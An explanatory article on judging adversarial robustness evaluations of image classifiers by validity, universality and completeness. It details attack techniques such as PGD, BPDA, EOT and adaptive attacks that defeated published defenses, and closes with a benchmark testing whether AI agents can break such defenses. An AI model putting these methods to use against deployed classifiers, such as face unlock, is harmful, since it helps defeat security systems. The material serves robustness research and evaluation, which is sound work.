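# Judging adversarial robustness benchmarks by validity, universality and completeness

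## What a robustness test measures and the three criteria for judging it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An altered input that makes the model fail while staying within the tester's limits is called an adversarial example. The standard illustration involves an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice to a photograph of a truck, and the classifier's answer changes to "ostrich". Such attacks also work outside the laboratory. Li, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification*, describe how a team from the company RealAI printed a doctored face photograph, stuck it to a pair of glasses and used the glasses to get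 past the face unlock of 19 commercial phones.

Researchers have proposed many defenses, such as training methods or input filters meant to make adversarial examples rarer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) cite seventeen papers to support their remark that most proposed defenses soon turn out to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still describes methodological flaws that make evaluations unreliable, and warns that a guarantee derived from a faulty test may be invalid.

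A published robustness score needs checking against three criteria before anyone relies on it. Validity is whether the score measures robustness at all, universality is whether the method works for different kinds of model and defense, and completeness is whether the test covers enough attacks, attackers and defenses to support the claim based on it. An assessor has to know what quantity the score represents before applying any of these criteria.

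### What the attacker may do

Checking a robustness claim requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues insist on one even for research unrelated to security, because a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. Without a threat model, a defense is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute with an unlimited attacker, who could paint over the picture or flip bits in the model's memory.

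An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. For example, the owner of a malware detector cares if a malicious program gets through, but may not care if an attacker tricks the detector into flagging a harmless one.

For images, the limit on the attacker is usually a distance. Write $F$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $x'$ for the altered image. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

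$$F(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad D(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ is the chosen distance and $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, is the largest change that the threat model allows. Three distances recur in the literature. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\ell_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, and $\ell_0$ is the number of altered pixels, however drastic each alteration. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 lets the attacker nudge every pixel by up to eight steps. An $\ell_0$ budget of 8 lets the attacker repaint eight pixels completely. A score published without its distance is unreadable.

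The distance limit stands in for a requirement that is harder to define, which is that the change must leave the picture's true content alone. Li and colleagues point out that results mean nothing when the budget is so large that people can see the tampering. In other domains, size may be the wrong limit altogether. A malware author, for example, can rewrite as much of a program as they like, provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-distance threat models match real attackers badly, but defend them, arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. However, a good score under a small $\ell_\infty$ budget does not imply robustness to stickers, rotations or bad lighting.

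The remaining part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model and its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would move the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be the model's confidence in every category or just the winning label. Black-box attackers can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they fool the target model too. Access made a large difference when Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested image classifiers in *CANARY*. White-box attacks made the ResNet model misclassify 96.5% of images on average, compared with 49.9% for black-box attacks.

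Carlini and colleagues assume white-box access by default. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer may keep a small, replaceable secret, such as a key, but must assume the enemy knows the method. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker with the same goal and budget, but the reverse is not true.

### Why an attack can only bring the number down

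Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. To see how robust accuracy depends on the budget, it helps to start from a single input and its smallest adversarial perturbation, the least distance at which any altered version fools the model:

$$r(x) = \min \{\, D(x, x') : F(x') \neq y \,\}.$$

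If the model already gets $x$ wrong, $r(x)$ is zero. The true robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$, over $n$ test inputs, is then the share of inputs whose smallest adversarial perturbation exceeds the budget:

$$RA(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \, \#\{\, i : r(x_i) > \epsilon \,\}.$$

A test that counts the images that survive a fixed budget and a test that reports average distances are therefore two ways of summarizing the same $n$ numbers. Similarly, fixed-budget attacks look for any error within $\epsilon$, while minimum-norm attacks look for the closest error. *AttackBench* (2024), a framework for ranking attacks, criticizes the platform DEEPSEC for testing at only one arbitrary budget. The choice of budget can change which model ranks higher. Suppose half of model P's images have $r = 2$ and half have $r = 20$, while all of model Q's have $r = 6$. When the budget rises from 4 to 8, Q's score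 falls from 100% to zero, while P's stays at 50%.

Testers rarely know $r(x)$. Li and colleagues note that verifying such properties of a neural network is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large network. Testers instead look for upper and lower bounds on $r(x)$. An attack searches for a misclassified $x'$, and if it finds one at distance $d$, then $r(x)$ is at most $d$. Anyone can check that counterexample. If a search within $\epsilon$ finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one, and the result alone does not show which. Only a mathematical proof that the model answers correctly throughout the allowed region gives a lower bound on $r(x)$, and that bound holds only for the inputs the proof covers.

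Suppose the true value for an image is 5, and a crude attack gets down to 9 while a better one gets down to 6. At a budget of 8, a tester will list the image as robust after running only the crude attack, but as broken after running the better one, even though the model and the image are the same.

Random trials are no substitute for a deliberate search for failures, because an attacker who searches does not face the odds of random sampling. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, in which case a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

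The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. Attack A, at the agreed budget, breaks 300 of the 900, leaving 600 and a measured robust accuracy of 60%. Attack B, at the same budget, breaks 500, leaving 400 and a measured robust accuracy of 40%. The two figures are consistent because each is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. B's bound is tighter, so it supersedes A's, and a stronger attack may later supersede B's.

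Testers can lower the ceiling without running a new attack if they have kept the results for each image and count an image as broken when either attack broke it. If all of A's 300 images are among B's 500, the ceiling stays the same. If the two sets do not overlap, A and B together break 800 images and the ceiling falls to 10%. Averaging the two scores gives 50%, which is too high because B alone gives a lower score.

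Attack success rates can also mislead because researchers calculate them differently. Sun and colleagues exclude inputs that the model gets wrong before the attack. Attack A broke 300 of the 900 images that the model originally got right, so its success rate by this method is 33.3%. The formula in Li and colleagues' review divides all wrong answers under attack by all inputs. By that formula, the same attack on the same model scores 40% (400 of 1,000), because the 100 original mistakes are also counted.

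Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which also makes models hard to compare. Suppose one defense has a measured robust accuracy of 60% and a rival has 40%. The first may not be more robust, because the whole difference could come from an attack that happened to suit the rival's weaknesses. A ranking needs bounds that are about equally tight, and running the same attack on both models does not guarantee that.

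### Libraries, platforms and benchmarks

People use the terms "attack library", "test platform" and "benchmark" loosely for robustness testing software, but the differences matter to an assessor. An attack library, such as CleverHans, Foolbox or IBM's ART, provides attack implementations that users call from their own code. A test platform, such as DEEPSEC or RealSafe, bundles attacks, defenses, models and metrics so that users can run whole evaluations. A benchmark fixes the data, attacks and rules so that different people's models can be compared in one table. RobustBench, for instance, ranks models by how well they withstand a single standard attack method, AutoAttack.

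Sun and colleagues sort the tools in roughly this way, calling RobustBench's group "evaluation databases". A table in the same paper has only two groups, toolkits and frameworks, and puts RobustBench beside DEEPSEC. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls CleverHans, Foolbox and ART platforms. Whatever the label, an assessor needs to find out who chose the attacks and their settings. A benchmark's maintainers make those choices, whereas a library leaves them to the user, so a reader learns very little from "we tested with Foolbox" about how hard anyone tried to break the model. The choice of attacks can also be limited. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, each of the existing tools implemented fewer than 10 of the 15 attacks in that paper's own evaluation, and most of the attacks they did offer were white-box.

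An earlier survey of attacks and defenses, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), had already called for more than libraries. It wanted a common benchmark platform because most papers in the field came without public code, let alone the parameters of their methods. In the workflow it sketches, attackers generate adversarial examples, crowd workers confirm that people can still recognize the images, and defenders then produce a network for testing. The human check is sensible because it directly tests what the distance $D$ only approximates. But the order of the steps is a problem, because an attacker who finishes before the defended network exists cannot take the defense into account.

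### Validity, universality and completeness

The three terms come from Sun and colleagues, who use them to group the faults of earlier platforms and libraries but do not define them. The grouping is somewhat untidy. For example, they list the lack of baseline results for comparison under completeness, though this is arguably a matter of presentation. The upper-bound argument allows stricter definitions.

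**Validity** is the degree to which an evaluation's result measures the robustness it claims to measure. An assessor can ask whether the test would have shown it if the model were not robust. An attack with a bug in its code, or with too few search steps, would not have, so the 60% it reports is only an upper bound that may be far above the true value. The question also applies to scores that involve no search for adversarial examples. Sun and colleagues mention neuron coverage, which is roughly the share of a network's units that the test inputs activate. Several platforms adopted it before experiments found that it had very little correlation with robustness.

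**Universality** is the degree to which an evaluation gives sound and comparable results across model architectures and types of defense. A ranking of ceilings requires the same procedure to be about as hard on models built differently. This is difficult to achieve because, as Carlini and colleagues warn, every attack makes assumptions about the model, and the best attack on one model may do much worse on another. Some metrics require a particular network structure, so they can't be computed for other models at all. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* makes a related distinction between whether two attack success rates estimate comparable quantities and whether each estimate is accurate.

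**Completeness** is the degree to which an evaluation covers the attacks, threat models and defenses relevant to its claim. To judge it, an assessor looks for attackers that the claim covers but nobody has tried. If a defense's designers claim robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of at most 1.5, Carlini and colleagues hold that only an adversarial example within that limit breaks the defense. Finding one within a small $\ell_\infty$ limit is useful research and may show that the defense has little practical value, but it does not refute the claim. A narrow test can thus be complete for a narrow claim but badly incomplete if the claim is later broadened to "secure against adversarial attack".

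Two technical terms sound like these criteria but are unrelated to them. A *complete* verifier is a program that, given enough time, always determines whether an adversarial example exists within a stated budget of a particular input. An evaluation can use one and still leave out most of the relevant threat models. A *universal* perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier when added to almost any image. An evaluation that includes universal perturbations may still work for only one architecture.

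A test can do well on one criterion and fail another. DEEPSEC, the best-known case, brought 16 attacks and 13 defenses into one uniform setting, which was broad coverage for 2019. But Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, found the results fundamentally flawed and misleading, partly because the platform tested each defense with attacks crafted against undefended models. A robust accuracy from such a test is still an upper bound, but since the attacks were not adapted to the defenses, nothing suggests that the bound is tight or that it is equally loose for all 13 defenses.

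Clean accuracy is as universal as a metric can be, since anyone can compute it for any classifier, but it has little validity as a measure of robustness. Li and colleagues, who grade about 35 indicators by relevance, put it in the lowest grade, for indicators that cannot themselves assess adversarial robustness. Research papers often report results that are highly valid but less universal and complete. For example, an expert might spend weeks designing an attack that lowers one defense's robust accuracy from 60% to 5%. This is highly valid evidence about that defense, but the attack may be useless against others, and a paper that reports only this attack has not covered other threat models.

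### Where the demands come from

Two of the three criteria, validity and completeness, had appeared in some form by 2019. That year, Carlini and colleagues complained of "incorrect or incomplete" evaluations, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* called for "correct and complete" ones. Correctness in this sense is close to validity. Universality comes instead from lists of properties that platform builders want their platforms to have.

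DEEPSEC's builders, at Zhejiang University, wanted a platform to be uniform (comparing methods under the same settings), comprehensive (including the representative attacks and defenses), informative (reporting a rich set of metrics) and extensible (accepting new methods easily). In the appendix to the Canary paper, Sun and colleagues list five design principles. Fairness means evaluating on an equal footing, or using parameters that correct for an unequal one. Universality means using rigorous metrics that apply to all types of models, and also including the most representative models, attacks and defenses, so it covers much of completeness as defined above. The other three are extensibility, clearness (an intuitive result that places a model relative to a baseline) and quick deployability (running on any device without laborious setup).

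These are good properties for software, but neither list explicitly requires the robustness measurement to be correct. Canary's call for rigorous metrics comes closest, while DEEPSEC's four properties don't address correctness. A platform could be uniform, comprehensive, informative and extensible even if every attack in it was too weak to find anything. The omission seems to matter, given what Carlini found in DEEPSEC.

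Li and colleagues' review instead gives three rules for measuring robustness. The first is to use attacks sensibly. Some attacks suit only a particular kind of model, so their failure against other models reveals little about robustness. Testers should also vary the parameters to get attacks of different strength, because default settings are not enough. This rule calls for both validity and universality. The second rule is to report accuracy on unaltered inputs, because defensive training often lowers it, and a gain in robustness is not acceptable if ordinary performance suffers. None of the three criteria quite captures this rule, which guards against a model that scores well under attack but is no use on ordinary inputs.

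Their remaining rule is to choose the analysis that fits the practical need. They write that robustness in theory calls for the worst case, but that people in practice often judge it by average effect and should then report the variance as well. This conflicts somewhat with Carlini and colleagues, who argue that every motive for testing robustness, security or otherwise, requires a sense of the model's maximum vulnerability. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds if the report states whether it gives the worst case or the average. An average over several attacks can estimate how a model would fare against a known mix of attackers who do not adapt. But it is not robust accuracy as defined above, and with attacks A and B it was ten percentage points higher than an upper bound on robust accuracy that the tester already had.

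## Checking that the attacks are strong enough

A weak attack makes measured robust accuracy too high, so the first check on validity is whether the attack was strong enough. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most widely used white-box attack, and many robustness tests have given wrong results because PGD failed without anyone noticing.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD works by raising a loss, a number that is small when the classifier confidently gives the right label and grows as the classifier moves toward a wrong one. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attack runs as follows:

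1. Pick a random starting image within $\epsilon$ of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the classifier gets the image wrong.

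Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write one round of this as

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and Proj is the pulling back in step 4. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels, the step is 2, and a pixel with an original value of 100 starts at 103. While its gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, and then 108, because 109 would exceed the budget. It stays at 108 unless changes to other pixels reverse the sign of its gradient.

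The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a simpler attack that takes a single step from the original image. Designers also use PGD for defense through adversarial training, in which they attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images.

Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on ordinary photographs, at a budget of 8 levels, generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but that an attack on one defense took a million. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a tester has little reason to stop early. They also recommend trying at least ten random starting points. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeated attempts can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.

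### Gradient masking

All of this depends on useful gradients. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to attacks without removing its adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense's design can cause gradient masking, and an attack technique for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation with abrupt jumps. One example is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.67 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.71 flips a digit. Athalye and colleagues get around such jumps with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the defended network unchanged to get its output, but replace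 the jump with a smooth function when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still leads to adversarial examples.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. BPDA lowered this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a comparatively weak attack, which did not make the model robust to a stronger one.

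Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the input or the network, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws at each step. One defense randomly resized and padded images. Its designers had dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible. The defense kept 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack but 0% under EOT.

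Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very deep computations because the gradient is a product of factors from successive layers. A hundred factors of one half multiply to about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred factors of two to about $10^{30}$, and neither is much use for choosing a direction. Some defenses create this depth by running the image through a network many times to clean it up before classifying it. An attacker can avoid differentiating through this long computation by using BPDA, or by searching over a different variable, chosen so that the cleaning step does not change the resulting images. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy under attack of one such defense, PixelDefend, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

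Designers can also mask gradients by accident. Tramèr and colleagues found a defense that passed its outputs through $\log(\exp(y))$. This equals $y$ mathematically, but computing it made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the operation broke the defense.

### Defenses that fell to better attacks

Defensive distillation was an early and influential case. Its designers trained a network with its internal scores divided by a large constant, then removed the constant at test time. They reported that this cut attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. But removing the constant made the scores so large that the model's confidence rounded to exactly 100%, and the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) instead used losses computed from the raw scores, and its attacks succeeded 100% of the time. *AUTO-ART*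 (Talluri, 2026), a survey and testing framework, dates the arms race between defenses and attacks to this result.

A year later the problem turned out to be common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the threat models their designers had chosen. The other two defenses both used forms of adversarial training, and the team could not reduce their claimed robustness.

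The natural response was to demand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense under test. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defense papers that included one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses from top conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one without new techniques. They argue that the defenses' designers had the right tools but used them badly, for example by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

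Their account of a defense called k-Winners-Take-All shows what fitting an attack involves. In each layer of the network, this defense keeps only the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input changes which values are kept, so the output jumps. The designers intended this to ruin gradients. They reported that a version with adversarial training had 50.0% robust accuracy under attacks of 20 to 40 steps.

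Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate without reliably improving. They plotted the loss around a few images and found that it was flat over tiny distances and then jumped, so each gradient described only the plateau where it was computed. They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at every step. After 100 of these steps, robust accuracy was 0.16%.

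Defenses can also fail for reasons other than masking. The Odds are Odd tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an input and checking how much the model's scores shifted. PGD pushes the model's confidence in the wrong answer unusually high, while minimum-norm attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the answer back. Both patterns are easy to spot, and the designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the adversarial example the same scores as that image. Once they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of their adversarial examples.

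The gradients in this case worked well enough, but the original attacks maximized a quantity that did not correspond to getting past the defense, so running them for more steps would not have helped. An assessor should therefore check what quantity an attack maximizes, as well as how long it runs.

### AutoAttack and its four components

Few people can spend weeks designing an attack for each model they test. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack as a strong default that needs no manual tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its ranking.

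- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. This removes a setting that testers often choose badly.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 changes none of its answers but can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as in defensive distillation. The new loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the multiplication cancels out.
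- **FAB** is a minimum-norm attack. It approximates the model's decision boundary by a flat surface, moves to the nearest point on it, and repeats.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. Talluri recounts that in all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had published, often by more than ten percentage points.

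Looking at each component separately helps show what it adds. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* for two networks they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The settings were identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The table gives each network's accuracy.

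| Attack | Ordinary run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD-CE | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD-DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 20.3% | 10.4% |

On the ordinary network, APGD-DLR caused most of the drop in the score, and adding the other three attacks lowered it by only one more point. Square Attack was the weakest of the four there, as expected, because it doesn't use the gradient. On the masked network, it was the strongest by more than six points. AutoAttack's combined score is lower than any single attack's because different attacks succeeded on different images.

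A tester who used only ten-step PGD would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order. The masked network scored about four points higher on that test, but AutoAttack showed that it was only half as robust as the other.

A good score against AutoAttack is still limited evidence of robustness, because AutoAttack is a fixed procedure. Three of its four components need usable gradients, and Carlini and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks also do poorly when a model randomizes its behavior. AutoAttack does not adjust its objective to a new kind of defense, such as a detector. It gives a much tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than a quick PGD run does, but an adaptive attack may still lower that bound.

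### Masking in TRADES training

Both networks in the table came from TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that many researchers use as a baseline. Its designers did not set out to hide gradients. TRADES minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$\text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \cdot \max_{\delta} \text{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack within the budget can shift the model's output from its output on the clean image, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. Training can reduce the second term by making the model stable or by making the training attack fail, and Li, Liang and colleagues think the attack does sometimes fail. During some periods of the masked runs, the model classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

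How often masking occurs depends on the training settings. The team trained ten networks for each combination of settings and counted a run as masked if its accuracy under ten-step PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. With 256 images per training batch, all ten runs were masked at $\beta = 1$, seven at $\beta = 3$ and none at $\beta = 6$. Larger batches and smaller learning rates also reduced masking. Masking was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where it appeared in one of six runs at $\beta = 1$ and in none at higher values.

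These results matter to an assessor because a published score for one TRADES network may not hold for another trained with the same code. Researchers, including this team in their standard set-up, also often keep the version of a network that scores best against PGD during training, which will tend to favor any versions that mask their gradients.

The team's remedy uses the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). When an attack finishes, FOSC estimates how much more the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient at that point held everywhere. A value near zero suggests that the attack has gone as far as it can, while a large value suggests that it got stuck. Whenever FOSC passed a threshold, the team added random noise to the images in the next ten training batches. This reduced the average gap between PGD accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy from 14.7 points to 4.5, which is about the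 size of the gap in ordinary runs.

However, FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so a defense with perfectly flat shattered gradients would get an ideal score. FOSC is informative about TRADES because the gradients of TRADES are erratic rather than zero.

### Warning signs and how to look for them

An assessor can often detect a failed attack by comparing it with a weaker one. An attacker who can do everything another can, and more, should never do worse. If they do, either the stronger attack was applied badly or the model is interfering with it. Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of this kind, and Carlini and colleagues turned them into practical checks.

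**Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks.** The tester runs FGSM and PGD at the same budget. If FGSM breaks more images, the tester plots the loss on a single image against the number of steps. If the loss keeps jumping back and forth, the attack may need a smaller step size. The tester also doubles the number of steps. If the success rate goes up, the attack had not finished, and the original robustness score was too high.

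**A very large budget should reduce the model's accuracy to chance or below.** On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same solid gray. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. If a tester measures 30% at this budget, the attack has missed a solution that requires no search. With no limit on the budget, accuracy should reach zero, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. A plot of accuracy against budget makes such failures easy to see, and the curve should never rise as the budget grows. The k-Winners-Take-All paper did not include this plot, which Tramèr and colleagues give as one reason the defense was hard to judge.

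**White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks.** Some black-box attacks estimate the gradient from the model's confidence values. Others, called hard-label attacks, use only the predicted label. They are slower, but a defense is less likely to disrupt them by accident. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, so a short run is a weak test. A tester can also craft adversarial examples on a similar undefended model and transfer them. This check would have caught thermometer encoding, because the paper that proposed it reported lower accuracy under a transfer attack (67%) than under a white-box attack (80%).

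Attacks should be compared image by image. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 500 images and a black-box attack breaks 300. The totals look fine, but if 100 of the 300 are not among the 500, the white-box attack missed 100 adversarial examples that a less informed attacker found. What those images have in common may show why the white-box attack missed them.

Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, and so usually can't disprove a claim of robustness below about 50%. The k-Winners-Take-All paper used a transfer attack as its main black-box test and called it the strongest available.

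**Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.** Carlini and colleagues suggest taking about a hundred images and trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each. The test is crude, but gradient masking cannot interfere with it.

Failing any of these checks is strong evidence that the score is too high, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it is accurate, because a defense may weaken all the attacks at once and leave their order unchanged. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network and had passed all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks. In one of their experiments, an adversarially trained network kept 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and adding the noise raised this to 60.6%. When the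 team averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without the defense.

Popovic and colleagues object to a trend of treating passing a checklist as proof that a defense does not rely on masking. Athalye and colleagues, who wrote some of these checks, cautioned that their signs of masking might not cover all cases, and Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

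### Debugging the attack and planting an adversarial example

Comparing final scores shows that something is wrong, but often doesn't show what it is. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) examine the attack as it runs. They define six indicators of failure that a program can compute, and pair them with fixes.

- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it.
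- **Unstable predictions:** the model gives different outputs when it sees the same input again.
- **Silent success:** the attack passed through an adversarial example on its way but returned a later image that the model gets right.
- **Incomplete optimization:** the loss was still improving when the steps ran out.
- **Transfer failure:** the attack fooled the substitute model that supplied the gradients, but not the model under test.
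- **Unconstrained failure:** the attack fails even with no limit on the budget.

Silent success is a programming mistake that is easy to fix: the attack only has to store the best image it has found. The indicators are good at finding known faults, but they are less likely to reveal that a smoothly running attack is searching in the wrong place. Such an attack can make steady progress on a badly chosen loss and stop at a point from which it cannot reach better adversarial examples.

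In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack on a problem with a known answer. They keep most of the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one that has only two classes. They train the new layer to put the original image and slightly noisy copies of it in one class, and at least one other point within the budget in the other, so that an adversarial example is certain to exist for that image. The tester then runs the same attack on the modified network. If it finds no adversarial example there, its failure on the real network is very weak evidence that the network is robust. When the team applied this test to thirteen published defenses, the original evaluations of eleven failed it, while the stronger attacks that had later broken those defenses passed.

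This is more convincing than comparing two attacks, which may both be weak. But the test is one-sided, because an attack can pass and still be too weak if the planted example is easier to find than those in the real network. To make the task reasonably hard, the team checks how often random guessing would solve it. The method also requires access to the network's internals and must be modified for defenses with unusual structures.

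### Different implementations of the same attack

PGD and APGD are algorithms, but a tester runs a particular implementation of them. AttackBench, the framework for ranking attacks, treats each implementation as a separate entry. *Evaluating the Evaluators* summarizes AttackBench's results for 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

AttackBench gives every attack the same query budget, so that an attack that restarts many times doesn't have an unfair advantage over one that runs once. Each forward pass, in which the network computes an output, and each backward pass, in which it computes a gradient, counts toward the budget. AttackBench also records the best perturbation found at any point in the run, which rules out silent success, where an attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it.

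It then plots the network's accuracy against the perturbation budget for each attack. A combined curve shows the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget, which is the best result known for that network. An attack's local optimality is based on the area between its own curve and the combined one, scaled so that an attack that matches the combined curve everywhere gets 1, or 100%. Global optimality is the average of local optimality over all the networks, so an attack that does well on only one architecture scores poorly.

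The APGD attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with the AdvLib library's code, but 26% with the code in IBM's ART. AttackBench says such differences often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. It also found attacks that crashed under certain conditions or mixed up the numbering of the labels. The implementation can therefore matter more than the choice between two algorithms, so an assessor should check that a report gives the library, its version and all the settings as well as the name of the attack.

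Optimality has a similar limitation to the warning signs. It compares an attack with the best of the attacks tested, and the true smallest perturbation is unknown. If a network masked its gradients so well that all 102 attacks did about equally badly, they would all score close to 100% on it. A high rank on the AttackBench leaderboard is a good reason to try an implementation first, but it doesn't show that the attack suits a new defense.

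### The cost of adaptive attacks and their automation

The strongest evidence still comes from an expert who studies the defense and tries to break it. This takes a lot of time, and much of that time isn't spent looking for weaknesses. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long re-implementing them as evaluating their security. Carlini and colleagues also estimate that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one sets out to re-evaluate earlier ones.

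Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses they studied. Their argument applies well to fixed procedures such as AutoAttack, but less clearly to language-model agents, which can read a defense's code, write an attack, look at the result and try again.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break defenses against adversarial examples. From more than 600,000 research papers, they selected 211 that proposed sufficiently different defenses and had public code. Most of that code still did not run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified implementations from a course that teaches people to evaluate defenses. An agent gets the code, a perturbation budget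 and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within that budget. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

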